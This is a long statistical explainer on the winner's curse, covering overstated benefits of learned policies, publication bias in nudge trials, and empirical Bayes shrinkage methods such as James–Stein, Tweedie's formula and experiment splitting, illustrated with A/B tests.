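Some decision-makers train a model to predict each person's outcome under every available treatment, then give each person the treatment with the best prediction. Such a rule is called a policy. Because it picks the best prediction separately for each person, the chosen predictions tend to be too high. If the analyst uses the same model to estimate the policy's benefit, the estimate includes those errors.

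In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) found 55 papers from ten years of *Management Science* that learned a policy from data and reported its benefit. All but two estimated the benefit from a model's predictions, and 35 used the same model that had chosen the policy.

Researchers tested how large the error can be by simulating the assignment of refugees to towns. Earlier studies had predicted that matching refugees to towns by algorithm would raise employment by 22% to 75%. In the simulation, a refugee's chance of finding work depended on the person and on the town, but not on the combination. Because all 43 towns were full, swapping refugees between them could not change expected employment, so the true gain from matching was zero. The researchers trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, used them to assign 1,000 new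 ones, and repeated the assignment 250 times. The type of model used in one of the earlier studies still predicted gains of around 60%, and two other types predicted smaller gains.

Evaluating a learned policy with a second model trained on separate data may not reduce the overstatement, because the second model can make the same mistakes as the first. Fresh data does solve the problem in a test of two checkout pages, because the average outcome on each page is an unbiased estimate.

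Bastani and colleagues prove this with an example in which the outcome rises in a straight line with the dose of a treatment, then falls steeply to zero at the maximum dose. Suppose the fall begins at 99% of the maximum. A straight line fitted to evenly spread doses explains 96% of the variation in outcomes, so the model seems to fit well. The maximum dose would be chosen because its predicted outcome is the highest, at 99.5% of the best possible outcome, but its actual outcome is zero. A second model fitted to new data would give the same line and seem to confirm the prediction. Their other example produces a similar error even though the model has the right form, because standard techniques for stabilizing estimates distort its predictions where data are scarce.

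A safer method, inverse probability weighting, uses only real outcomes. The analyst looks at people who happened to receive the treatment the policy would have given them, and gives more weight to those who were less likely to receive it. The estimate is essentially unbiased if the original assignments were random and the analyst learned the policy from other data. But with 43 towns it is very noisy, because few refugees will have gone to the town the policy recommends for them.

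Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) used this method to answer the criticism of their refugee-matching work. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* reanalyses the real data from their 2018 study, in which 33.7% of the refugees had found work. The original model predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points. Inverse probability weighting gave 14.2 points (95% interval −0.4 to 28.8), and a version that also used the model's predictions gave 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6). On newer data, the model predicted 8.4 points and weighting gave 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7).

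Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive their original results. They suggest that their models pulled extreme predictions toward the average, which would have offset the curse. The similar estimates are some reassurance, but the intervals include both no gain and about twice the predicted gain. Bastani and colleagues say that the simulation doesn't prove the real policies ineffective. It does show that a large predicted gain is poor evidence of a real one, since the same method can predict a large gain when there is none.

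### Nudges and publication bias

A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented, such as a reminder letter or a simpler form. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two of the largest government "nudge units" in the United States. Nudges increased take-up of the desired behaviour by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the government trials.

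The government sample included every trial the two units had run, whether it worked or not. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by the low power of the academic studies. Most of the rest came from differences between the academic and government nudges.

Publication bias and the winner's curse both come from selecting results, but they mislead different people about different quantities. Suppose the shop in the example programme publishes only the tests that led to launches. Outsiders see an average estimate of 1.29 points and may take this as the effect of a typical new checkout page. They would be wrong by 1.39 points, because the typical page has an effect of −0.1. The shop's managers have seen every test, so they don't make that mistake. But if they forecast an average effect of 1.29 points for the launched pages, their forecast is about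 0.7 points too high, because the true effects of those pages average 0.59.

Publishing every test would correct the outsiders' impression of the average page but would not improve the managers' forecast. Similarly, the 1.4 points from the government trials is a fair estimate for the average nudge in that sample, but a city that picked the most successful of the 126 trials and expected the same result would probably be disappointed. The nudge units have an advantage over journal readers because their files include unsuccessful trials, which show how much nudges usually achieve.

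In replication projects, publication bias is easy to confuse with the overestimation that comes from selecting significant results. Kohavi and colleagues cite a 2015 project that repeated 100 psychology studies, 97% of which had reported significant results, and found effects half as large on average. Publication bias helps explain why so few insignificant results were available to repeat, but repeating mainly significant results would have produced smaller effects on average even if journals had published everything.

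The share of replications that reach significance is also a poor measure of overstatement, because it depends on their sample sizes. In one simulation in *Can the Replication Rate Tell Us About Publication Bias?* (2022), replications with the same power as the originals succeeded 55.2% of the time. Among significant originals, the ratio of the average replication effect to the average original effect varied little with how the replications' power was chosen, so it is the better measure of overstatement.

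### Other reasons why rollouts disappoint

A launched treatment can also fall short because conditions after the rollout differ from those in the test. Repeating the test with new users under the same conditions would expose the winner's curse, but might well reproduce the error caused by changed conditions. Correcting the original estimate for sampling noise doesn't remove that error either.

One possible difference is novelty, since regular customers may click on a new feature out of curiosity and then lose interest. If a page adds 0.6 points in its first two weeks and 0.2 points from then on, a two-week test can measure the early effect perfectly and still give a forecast three times too high. A longer test will reduce this error, but adding more visitors won't. The forecast can also be too low if customers need time to learn how a useful feature works.

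A treatment's effect may also differ because the people differ. *Meta-analysis with a single study* (van Zwet, Wiȩcek and Gelman, 2025) examined 18,368 Cochrane trials in 1,635 groups, each of which tested a single treatment. The median size of a treatment's average effect was 0.28, measured roughly in standard deviations of the outcome. A treatment's true effect typically varied between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.16 on the same scale, because patients, procedures and measurements differed.

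Selection makes this problem worse, since a trial with unusually responsive patients is more likely to reach significance. In a simulated copy of the database, significant trials overstated the size of the effect in their own patients by an average of 0.21, and the treatment's average effect across studies by 0.41. Their 95% intervals contained the effect in their own patients 90% of the time, but the average effect across studies only 63% of the time. A company that tests a page in one country and launches it in ten should therefore expect a larger shortfall than sampling noise alone would cause.

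Interference occurs when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. Suppose the shop has 1,000 discounted bicycles and will sell all of them anyway. A faster checkout page lets its visitors buy the bicycles before visitors to the old page can, so the test shows a clear gain. When everyone gets the new page, the shop still sells 1,000 bicycles. Refugee matching could have a similar problem if an algorithm sent many welders to a town with few welding jobs, but Bansak and colleagues assume that refugees don't affect one another's chances. Randomizing whole towns or markets instead of individuals can reduce this error, but usually makes the standard error larger.

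Finally, the effects of separate launches may not add up. One change might show the delivery charge earlier, and another might make delivery free. If each adds 0.5 points on its own, the two together may add only 0.6, because customers who no longer pay for delivery don't need an early warning about the charge. Adding the two results to estimate a year's progress would then overstate the gain by 0.4 points, even if each test gave an accurate estimate for a shop that had made neither change.

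## How does shrinkage correct the estimate?

Shrinkage removes the part of the overstatement that comes from sampling noise. It moves every raw estimate toward the average effect of comparable treatments, and moves noisy estimates further than precise ones. If the prior is right, the shrunk estimates are correct on average, even among treatments the shop launched because their raw estimates were high.

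### The formula

Suppose the true effects in a programme follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ², and a test with standard error s gives the raw estimate x. Before the test, the density of a true effect θ is proportional to exp(−(θ − μ)²/2τ²). For a given θ, the density of the estimate is proportional to exp(−(x − θ)²/2s²). Bayes' rule multiplies the two. Adding the exponents and completing the square gives another normal curve in θ, with

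posterior mean = w·x + (1 − w)·μ, where w = τ²/(τ² + s²),

posterior variance = τ²s²/(τ² + s²).

The weight w is the share of the variance in raw estimates that comes from real differences between treatments. In the example programme, real differences and noise each contribute a variance of 0.25, so w is one half. The checkout page's estimate of +1.2 becomes ½ × 1.2 + ½ × (−0.1) = +0.55 points. The posterior standard deviation is √0.125, or about 0.35, so the true effect has a 95% probability of lying between −0.14 and +1.24. The page very probably helps, but the expected gain from a million visitors is 5,500 extra buyers rather than the 12,000 implied by the raw estimate.

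Shrinkage raises low estimates for the same reason that it lowers high ones. A page that tested at −1.0 has an expected effect of −0.55. With a normal prior, every estimate moves the same fraction of the way toward μ, however extreme it is, but the fraction varies if the prior has fatter tails.

Shrinkage can change the ranking of the treatments only if their tests have different standard errors. A page that tested at +0.9 with a standard error of 0.25 has a weight of 0.8 and shrinks only to +0.70, so it now ranks above the page that tested at +1.2. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post, illustrates this with boxes of gold coins. Nine boxes hold 45 coins each, but their noisy labels range from 36 to 60. The tenth has a nearly exact label of 50. Choosing the box with the highest label yields 45 coins instead of about 50.

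### Why selection doesn't spoil it

Across all the tests the shop will ever run, the pages that test at +1.2 have true effects that average +0.55, the posterior mean. If the shop chooses launches using only the estimates, it can't separate the pages with lucky noise from those with large true effects. Whether it launches all of these pages or picks some at random, the true effects of the launched pages still average +0.55. The same is true at every other value of the estimate, so the shrunk estimates are right on average for any collection of launches chosen this way.

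In symbols, if m(x) is the posterior mean and S is the set of estimates that lead to a launch, then

E[θ − m(x) | x in S] = E[E(θ | x) − m(x) | x in S] = 0,

because m(x) equals E(θ | x) by definition. The proof doesn't need a normal prior, only a correct one.

The shop can check this by running 100 tests and launching every page with an estimate of at least +0.98. On average, the totals in percentage points are as follows.

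| | Number of tests | Raw estimates | True effects | Shrunk estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launched | 6.3 | 8.2 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Not launched | 93.7 | −18.2 | −13.8 | −13.8 |
| All | 100 | −10.0 | −10.0 | −10.0 |

The raw estimates are 4.4 points too high for the launches and 4.4 points too low for the rejected pages. The shrunk estimates are correct for both groups.

The argument also applies to picking the best of several options, provided the analyst conditions on all the estimates the selector compared. When the options' true effects are independent draws from a known prior, the other options' estimates add no information about the winner's true effect, so the same formula applies. For the best of ten changes in the example programme, shrinkage reduces the average estimate from 0.99 points to 0.44, the average true effect.

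Posterior intervals also keep their stated coverage after selection. Among launches in the example programme, the usual 95% confidence interval contains the true effect only about 78% of the time. The 95% posterior interval contains it 95% of the time, although it is about 30% shorter. Van Zwet and Cator prove that confidence intervals fall short of their stated coverage in this way, on average, in any field where small signal-to-noise ratios are more common than large ones and don't depend on the standard error. To check whether that is realistic, they collected 732 results from 51 medical articles, using preliminary analyses that researchers had run before choosing which variables to keep. Small values were the most common.

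The shrinkage correction requires the launch rule to use only the estimates. If the manager launches only the high-scoring pages that the designers also like, and the designers are good at judging pages, the launched pages will do better than their shrunk estimates. The designers' opinion is then evidence about the true effect, and the analyst should have included it in the prior.

### Unbiased for whom?

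Statisticians often describe shrinkage as accepting some bias in return for less variance, which is correct when we fix the true effect and imagine repeating the test. Van Zwet and Cator point out that the raw estimate is unbiased given the true effect but biased given the data, and that the reverse is true of the shrunk estimate. The average errors in the example programme are shown below, in percentage points.

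| Average taken over | Error of raw estimate | Error of shrunk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated tests of one page with a true effect of +0.5 | 0 | −0.30 |
| All pages whose raw estimate is +1.2 | +0.65 | 0 |

A manager who has just chosen a page knows that it tested at +1.2 but not its true effect, so the second row describes the manager's situation. Smith and Winkler call this a matter of "proper conditioning", since the decision-maker has to work from what is known at the time of the decision. The first row would matter to an auditor checking whether the testing equipment favoured one version over the other.

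The symmetry also holds for the absolute size of effects. For a normal prior centred on zero, van Zwet and Cator show that raw estimates overstate the average size by a factor of √(s² + τ²)/τ, and shrunk estimates understate it by the same factor. If s and τ are both 0.5 points, the true effects have an average size of 0.40 points, the raw estimates 0.56 and the shrunk estimates 0.28. Both kinds of estimate therefore get the average size wrong even without selection, though the shrunk estimates are off by fewer points.

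Among statistically significant results, the shrunk estimates are less biased than the raw ones. In this example, the raw estimates of those results average 1.30 points in size and the shrunk estimates 0.65, while the true effects average about 0.66. Van Zwet and Cator prove that the small bias of the shrunk estimates vanishes as the threshold rises, but the bias of the raw estimates does not. They conclude that anyone who concentrates on the striking results needs shrinkage to *reduce* bias.

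### Stein's paradox

Someone who distrusts priors can still find a reason to shrink. Fix the true effects of p treatments, with no assumption about where they came from, and measure everything in standard errors so that each estimate's noise has a variance of 1. The raw estimates then have an expected total squared error of p. Charles Stein showed in 1956 that another estimator can do better, and in 1961 he and Willard James published a formula for one. The James–Stein estimator multiplies every raw estimate by

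1 − (p − 2)/(x₁² + … + xₚ²).

With at least three treatments, the shrinkage estimator's expected total squared error is less than p, the expected total for the raw estimates, whatever the true effects are. García Rasines and Young (2022) note in *Empirical Bayes and Selective Inference* that with one or two treatments, any estimator that has a lower expected error than the raw estimates for some true effects has a higher one for others.

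The result seems paradoxical because the treatments can be unrelated. If an analyst shrank the estimates for a checkout page, a blood-pressure drug and a reminder letter together, the estimate for the drug would depend partly on how many people clicked on the page.

Gu and Walters (2022), in *Empirical Bayes Methods*, give a derivation that makes this less mysterious. Multiply all the raw estimates by 1 − b. The average squared error becomes

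(1 − b)² + b²A,

where A is the average of the squared true effects. The first term is what remains of the noise, and the second is the bias that shrinkage introduces. At b = 0 the error is 1. A tiny amount of shrinkage reduces the noise term by about 2b and adds only b²A, which is much smaller when b is small enough, so some shrinkage always helps. The best amount is b = 1/(1 + A).

A is unknown, but the squared raw estimates average about 1 + A, because noise adds 1 to each on average. James and Stein's formula, (p − 2)/(x₁² + … + xₚ²), therefore uses the raw estimates to estimate 1/(1 + A), the fraction by which to shrink them. The unrelated treatments help only in estimating this fraction. A version of the method for four or more treatments shrinks the estimates toward their average instead of zero.

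Gu and Walters illustrate the gain from shrinkage with an example from baseball. Efron and Morris used the results of 18 major-league players' first 45 times at bat to predict how each would hit for the rest of the season. On a transformed scale, the mean squared error was 1.11 for the raw averages and 0.348 for the James–Stein estimates.

James and Stein's guarantee, however, applies to the total error across all pages, and a shop that launches one page needs an accurate estimate for that page. Suppose ten pages each have a standard error of 0.5 points, and nine of them do nothing while the tenth truly adds 2 points. Shrinkage reduces the expected total squared error from 10 to 7.2, in units of the squared standard error. The expected squared error falls from 1 to 0.47 for each useless page, but it rises from 1 to 2.9 for the good page, which the shop would almost certainly launch. The estimator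 treats the good page's high result largely as noise and, on average, estimates its effect at about +1.35 points.

Efron (2019), in *Bayes, Oracle Bayes and Empirical Bayes*, makes the same distinction. Efron simulated 1,500 effects in two separate clusters and used the estimates themselves to determine how to shrink them. This cut the average squared error by more than 40%. If one cluster were traffic accidents and the other flood claims, an insurance actuary planning next year's rates might still welcome the lower average error, but would have to exclude the flood claims to draw conclusions about a particular accident rate.

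A shrunk estimate is right for the winner only if the treatments resemble draws from a common distribution, so Stein's result alone doesn't justify it. When they do, the James–Stein estimator approximates the posterior mean and is roughly as resistant to selection. The approximation loses some accuracy. In García Rasines and Young's example of ten treatments whose true effects are centred on zero and vary as much as the noise, the expected total squared error is 10 for the raw estimates, 6 for James–Stein and 5 for the exact posterior mean.

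### Does a Bayesian ever need to adjust for selection?

Philip Dawid argued in 1994 that a posterior distribution already accounts for all the data, so it is the same whether the analyst chose the treatment beforehand or because of its result. This agrees with the proof above, but Dawid called it a paradox, and Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, explains why it is troubling. Bayesians often use very vague priors, which hardly shrink the estimate. A Bayesian with such a prior would report that the best of ten pages adds 1.2 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 2.2. A frequentist would get the same numbers but would know they were too high.

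In the lecture notes *Selective Inference*, García Rasines blames the prior. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 5 points, for example, would move the shop's estimate only from +1.2 to +1.19. This prior seems to assume little because it is vague about each page, but it falsely implies that 84% of new checkout pages change the purchase rate by more than a point. If that were true, most high estimates would come from large effects, and the shop would hardly need to correct them.

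Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, shows how badly a wrong prior can affect intervals for selected effects. Yekutieli simulated 100,000 effects, most of them tiny, and selected the 932 whose estimates were more than about 3.1 standard errors from zero. The 95% posterior intervals from the true prior contained 95.3% of the selected effects. With a flat prior, the intervals contained 95.1% of all 100,000 effects but only 65.4% of the selected ones.

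#### When the other results matter

Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, examined a different assumption, that the treatments are independent draws from a fully known distribution. Senn simulated groups of ten drugs, with the variance of the noise four times that of the true effects, then took a random drug from each of 500 groups and the best-scoring drug from each of 500 others. The best-scoring drugs had higher estimates and higher true effects than the random ones. But the line relating true effect to estimate had nearly the same slope for both, 0.20 for the best-scoring drugs and 0.19 for the random ones, close to the 0.2 that the formula gives. A drug with a given estimate therefore had the same expected true effect whether it was picked at random or for its score.

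The results for the nine losing drugs don't change the estimate for the winner. Senn explains that knowing the prior exactly is like having already seen the true effects of thousands of drugs, so nine more noisy results add nothing. In practice, though, a chemist often tests ten variants of one compound, and if the compound is useless, all ten variants probably are too. Senn therefore added a level to the model, in which each group has its own average effect and the drugs in the group vary around that average.

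Suppose the shop's ten pages all come from one redesign, and half of the prior variance of 0.25 is between redesigns and half is between pages of the same redesign. The best page tested at +1.2. If the other nine averaged zero, its expected effect is +0.45 instead of +0.55, because their results suggest that the redesign as a whole has little effect. If the other nine averaged +0.5, the expected effect rises to +0.68. The winner's result is more credible when the other pages also did well.

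Even here, once the analyst has used all ten estimates, the page's rank has no further effect on the answer. Dawid's argument still holds, but the simple formula no longer works because it uses only the page's own estimate. The answer now also depends on how the prior splits the variance between redesigns and pages, and ten results from a single redesign aren't enough to determine that split. Dawid gave a related warning in a comment on Senn's 2013 post, that selecting after seeing the data can make a Bayesian answer much more sensitive to the choice of prior.

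#### When the page was bound to pass

Senn's post also describes a case in which a Bayesian can't ignore the selection. An experimenter splits 200 measurements of one treatment into ten samples of 20 and reports only the highest of the ten averages. The other nine samples measured the same treatment, so leaving them out hides relevant evidence.

The shop could also test one page ten times and report the best result, +1.2. An analyst who is told only that this was the best of ten should expect a true effect of about +0.30. An analyst who sees all ten results should average them and then shrink the average. If the other nine averaged zero, the overall average is +0.12, with a standard error of 0.16, and it shrinks to +0.10.

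Yekutieli drew a general distinction from this kind of case. Selection can act on the effect and the data together, for example when the shop draws a new page, tests it once and discards it if it fails. Yekutieli calls such an effect "random", and the ordinary posterior is correct. If the shop instead keeps retesting the same page until it passes and then reports the passing test, the effect is fixed and selection acts only on the data. The analyst must then divide the likelihood by the probability that an effect of that size would pass.

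In Yekutieli's example, students' abilities and exam noise each have a variance of 1, and a college admits students who score above zero. A professor who meets an admitted student with a score of 1 should predict an ability of 0.5. The prediction would fall to about 0.1 if every student, however weak, eventually scored above zero. It would be lower because the exam would then keep nobody out, whereas it kept most of the weak students out of the professor's class.

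The difference is even larger for the shop, because its threshold is harder to pass. If the shop tests each page once, a page with a passing estimate of +1.2 has an expected effect of +0.55. If it retests every page until it passes and doesn't report the number of attempts, a page with the same estimate has an expected effect of about −0.07, barely better than the −0.1 of an average page. Passing is then no evidence that a page is better than average, because every page eventually passes, and the estimate of +1.2 adds little because it is ordinary among estimates that reach the +0.98 threshold.

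This doesn't contradict Dawid either. Shop staff who have seen every failed attempt can pool all the results without any special adjustment, but an outsider who sees only the passing test has less data and needs a likelihood that reflects how that test was chosen. *A selection bias conflict and frequentist versus Bayesian viewpoints* discusses whether the two parties should draw different conclusions, using the example of a drug company that publishes only experiments with few failures.

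#### Adjusting as insurance

Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian selective inference*, find Yekutieli's distinction helpful but doubt that analysts can always tell which case they are in. They recommend adjusting for selection in general, as protection. The ordinary posterior is right on average over the prior, but it can be badly wrong for particular effects. In the example programme, a launched page has a shrunk estimate of at least +0.44, and its 95% posterior interval extends only 0.69 points below the estimate, so the interval can never contain a true effect below −0.25. That does little harm if launches of such pages are as rare as the prior implies, but if the prior is too optimistic, there will be more of them. Posterior intervals can also miss very strong effects. *Optimal post-selection inference for sparse signals* (2018) finds that, under one plausible selection rule, 90% intervals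 contain them less than half the time.

In Rasines and Young's simulation, the adjustment increased the average length of the 90% intervals only slightly, from 0.52 to 0.55, and made them much more reliable when the true effect was small. But half of the data in that simulation came from a second sample that had played no part in the selection, which a shop with only one test per page doesn't have.

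Harville (2022), in *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection*, observes that the adjustment is equivalent to changing the prior. García Rasines's version divides the prior by each effect's probability of selection. For the shop, a page that adds 1.4 points is 32 times as likely to pass as a page that does nothing. The adjustment therefore makes the odds of a useless page against a good one 32 times what the shop's own experience suggests. If the shop tests each page once, this changes a correct forecast of +0.55 for the checkout page into an incorrect one of −0.07. To guard against a wrong prior, the shop would do better to check the prior against its own past tests than to accept an error this large.

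## Where does the prior come from, and what if it is wrong?

Shrinkage requires the mean and spread of the true effects in a programme, which can't be observed directly. A company with a long record of experiments can estimate both from its raw estimates, because sampling noise widens their distribution by a known amount. In empirical Bayes, the analyst uses this estimated mean and spread as the prior to shrink each raw estimate. The results depend on how many past tests there are, whether the record is complete, and how closely those tests resemble the new one.

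### Fitting the prior to past tests

The analyst estimates the prior from the raw estimates and standard errors of all past tests, including the failures. In the example programme, the raw estimates average about −0.1 points and have a variance of about 0.5. Noise accounts for 0.25 of that variance, which leaves 0.25 for the true effects, or a standard deviation of 0.5. With a prior mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the checkout page's raw estimate of +1.2 gives a posterior mean of +0.55.

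Simple subtraction is less efficient when the standard errors differ, because it gives noisy tests as much influence as precise ones. Maximum likelihood solves this problem. If the true effects are normal, the raw estimate in test i comes from N(μ, τ² + sᵢ²), and the log-likelihood of the whole file is, apart from a constant,

−½ Σ [log(τ² + sᵢ²) + (xᵢ − μ)²/(τ² + sᵢ²)].

A computer searches for the μ and τ that maximize this. The same approach works for priors that are not normal. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) describes several that companies have used. At Microsoft's search engine Bing, Deng learned a prior from thousands of experiments. It combined a normal distribution with a spike at zero, for changes that do nothing.

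### Tweedie's formula

An analyst can also calculate posterior means without estimating the prior at all. Let g(θ) be the prior density and f(x) the density of raw estimates across the programme. If every test has the same standard error s, then

f(x) = ∫ g(θ) · exp(−(x − θ)²/2s²)/(s√(2π)) dθ.

Differentiating with respect to x multiplies the integrand by (θ − x)/s². Dividing the result by f(x) gives the average of (θ − x)/s² over the posterior distribution, so

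f′(x)/f(x) = (E[θ | x] − x)/s².

Rearranging gives Tweedie's formula:

E[θ | x] = x + s² · d/dx log f(x).

The prior no longer appears in the formula. The only inputs are the standard error and the distribution of the observed estimates, which the company has on file.

The second term depends on whether estimates become rarer or more common as x increases. In the example programme, they become rarer around +1.2, so a result of +1.2 is more likely to come from a smaller effect with good luck than from a larger one with bad luck. The slope of log f there is −(1.2 + 0.1)/0.5 = −2.6. Multiplying by s² = 0.25 gives a correction of −0.65, which brings the estimate to +0.55 again.

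Herbert Robbins reported the formula in 1956, and Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) examined it as a correction for selection. Geneticists use it too, because they test huge numbers of genetic variants and follow up the strongest results. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* explains how to estimate the density by dividing the range of z-values into equal-width bins, counting the results in each and fitting a smooth curve to the counts.

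The curve is least reliable in its tails, where the winners are. In a thousand tests from the example programme, about 33 estimates would reach +1.2 and only one or two would reach +2, so the slope at +2 would depend mostly on the shape assumed for the curve. *Two Modeling Strategies for Empirical Bayes Estimation* (Efron, 2014) compares this approach, which models the observed estimates, with modeling the true effects.

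### Letting the data choose the shape

Nonparametric maximum likelihood estimates the distribution of true effects without assuming a particular shape, such as a bell curve. The software lays a fine grid over the possible effects and finds the grid-point probabilities that make the observed estimates most likely. It then uses those probabilities as the prior to calculate posterior means.

A mixture of normal distributions is more flexible than a single normal distribution but more constrained than a distribution of arbitrary shape. For the Cochrane trials, *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* tried mixtures of one to six normal distributions and found that using more than four made no visible difference. The fitted mixture can also serve as a prior.

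*Better Priors for Bayesian Analysis of A/B Testing* (Pananos, 2026) shows how to calculate the fraction of a z-value to keep. If the z-value came from a component with variance σₖ², of which noise accounts for 1, the normal formula keeps (σₖ² − 1)/σₖ² of it. The fractions for the four Cochrane components are 29%, 66%, 83% and 97%. The analyst doesn't know which component the result came from, so the estimate averages these fractions, weighted by each component's probability given the z-value. A small z-value probably came from a narrow component and a very large one almost certainly came from a wide one, so the mixture keeps 56% of a z-value of 1, 68% of 2.4, 86% of 5 and 95% of 8.

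Pananos suggests this method for commercial testing platforms, which often know nothing about the change a customer is testing. The default prior at Datadog, one such platform, is normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5%. Under that prior, only about one change in 16,000 would raise or lower a metric by more than 20%. Pananos sees very large effects more often than this prior implies, sometimes with fairly small standard errors. Shrinking such results heavily may also make customers distrust the platform, because its figure differs from the one they calculate by hand.

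### Splitting each experiment

Coey and Cunningham (2019), in *Improving Treatment Effect Estimators Through Experiment Splitting*, treat shrinkage as a prediction problem. Their method works as follows:

1. Randomly divide the users in each past test into parts A and B, each with its own treatment and control group, and estimate the effect in both parts.
2. Across all the tests, fit a regression that predicts the estimate in part B from the estimate in part A.
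3. Use each test's prediction as its shrunk estimate.
4. Repeat with new random divisions and average the predictions.

The estimate in part B equals the true effect plus noise that is independent of part A, so the best prediction of B's estimate from part A is also the best prediction of the true effect. This holds even if the effects and the noise are not normally distributed.

If the shop splits its tests into equal halves, each half has a noise variance of 0.5, and the regression line has a slope of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5), or one third. But the correct weight for the full test is one half. For the normal case, Coey and Cunningham give a conversion that produces this weight, b/(γ(1 − b) + b), where b is the slope and γ is the share of users in part A. They know of no simple conversion for the general case, so the method tends to shrink estimates somewhat too much.

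They tried it on 226 tests run on Facebook's News Feed in 2018, each with 10 to 11 million people. The outcome was the percentage change in posts per person. To measure accuracy, they set aside half of each test's data and compared every estimator's predictions with the results in that half.

| Estimator | Mean squared error relative to raw estimates |
|---|---|
| Raw estimates | 1.00 |
| James–Stein | 0.68 |
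| Tweedie's formula | 0.64 |
| Splitting, using posts only | 0.64 |
| Splitting, using posts and 23 other metrics | 0.56 |

The best version's error was 44% lower than that of the raw estimates and 18% lower than that of James–Stein. These figures understate the improvement, because noise in the held-out half adds the same amount to every estimator's error.

Splitting did no better than Tweedie's formula when both used only data on posts. The further gain came from adding other metrics, such as likes, comments and link clicks. If posts jump in a test but the metrics that usually move with them don't, the jump is probably noise. Coey and Cunningham used a lasso, a regression that drops weak predictors, to combine the metrics.

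Using the other metrics also changed the ranking of the tests. James–Stein shrinkage left the ranking almost the same as in the raw estimates, because all the tests were about the same size. In the held-out data, the effects of the top 10% of tests added up to 6.83% when ranked by the lasso estimates and 4.36% when ranked by the raw estimates.

The 226 tests were a convenience sample from one product, so other companies may gain more or less. Splitting can also fail to help. When there are 100 past tests and the variance of the true effects is a tenth of the noise variance, Coey and Cunningham find it better to ignore each test's own result and predict the programme's average.

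### Why the tails matter

With a normal prior, the posterior mean is a linear function of the raw estimate. Using a normal prior at Bing would be a serious mistake. Azevedo and colleagues describe a prior close to the one they estimated from Bing's tests, a Student t distribution with 1.31 degrees of freedom. A Student t distribution resembles a normal one but has fatter tails, especially when the degrees of freedom are low. With 1.31 degrees of freedom, its variance is infinite.

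The effects are percentage improvements in a key metric. The prior has a centre of −0.0009% and a scale of 0.003%, so about half of all ideas have effects within 0.003 percentage points of the centre. A typical test with 20 million users has a standard error of 0.0224%, more than seven times the prior's scale. Most ideas therefore have effects far too small for the test to detect, but about one in 200 improves the metric by more than 0.08%.

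Azevedo and colleagues compare this prior with a normal one that matches the mean and variance of the test results. The normal prior has a standard deviation of 0.0182% and shrinks every estimate to about 40% of its original value.

| Raw estimate, in standard errors | Raw estimate (%) | Posterior mean with the Student t prior (%) | Posterior mean with the normal prior (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.011 | 0 | 0.003 |
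| 2.39 | 0.054 | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| 3.61 | 0.081 | 0.050 | 0.031 |

The Student t prior cuts the second result in the table by four fifths, even though that result is statistically significant. It cuts the third by less than two fifths. An estimate of 0.054% usually comes from a tiny effect and good luck, but luck alone rarely produces 0.081%, and some ideas really are that good. Under the normal prior, only about one idea in 300,000 has an effect above 0.08%, so that prior attributes most of the third result to noise. The normal prior's forecast is twice the correct one for the second result and only about 60% of the correct one for the third.

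Researchers have also found fat tails at Facebook and eBay. Azevedo and colleagues recommend that a company check whether its tails are fat before building anything more elaborate. The answer also affects how strong a result should be to justify a launch.

### What a wrong prior costs

Shrunken estimates remain valid after selection if the prior is correct. *Overcoming the winners curse*, a paper on tests at Amazon, states the same condition. To see how much an error in the prior can matter in the example programme, suppose the true τ is 0.5 but the analyst assumes 0.25 or 1.

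| Assumed τ | Weight on the raw estimate | Estimate for the page that tested at +1.2 | Probability that the page helps | Average forecast for launched pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | +0.16 | 76% | 0.18 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.5 | +0.55 | 94% | 0.59 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | +0.94 | 98% | 1.01 |

The launched pages, which had raw estimates of at least +0.98, have true effects that average 0.59. The forecasts from the two wrong priors are each off by about 0.42 points, one too low and the other too high, while the raw estimates are too high by an average of 0.69. In this programme, an analyst can therefore be wrong about the spread by a factor of two and still forecast better than one who makes no correction.

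An error in the prior's mean matters less for the checkout page. If the analyst assumes an average effect of zero instead of −0.1 points, the page's estimate rises only from +0.55 to +0.60. The mean has more influence in noisier tests, where the prior gets more weight.

### Too few past tests, or a selected file

A small number of past tests gives a poor estimate of τ. Suppose the analyst knows the mean but has only 20 of them from the example programme. In 95% of such samples, the estimated weight will lie between 0 and 0.71, which puts the checkout page's forecast between −0.10 and +0.82. With 200 tests, the weight will usually lie between 0.39 and 0.59, and the forecast between +0.40 and +0.66.

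*Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (Dimmery, Bakshy and Sekhon, 2019) reports more encouraging results for small numbers of versions. In simulations based on 17 Facebook experiments, each comparing between 3 and 72 versions of a message, shrinkage reduced the total squared error in every experiment, by about 15% on average. Most of the possible gain was available with about ten versions. But shrinkage made some estimates less accurate, mostly those at the extremes, which include the likely winners.

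An analyst with few tests can account for uncertainty about τ by giving τ its own prior. If values of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 seem equally likely beforehand, the checkout page's expected effect is +0.71. This is higher than the +0.55 for a τ known to be 0.5, because a result as high as +1.2 is evidence that effects vary widely. Uncertainty about the spread acts much like a fat-tailed prior.

A large set of past results can give a worse prior than a small one if the results were selected. Suppose the shop keeps records only of launched pages. Their raw estimates average 1.29 points with a variance of just 0.07, less than the variance of the noise alone. The analyst would conclude that the true effects don't vary and forecast +1.29 for every new page, even one that tested at −1.

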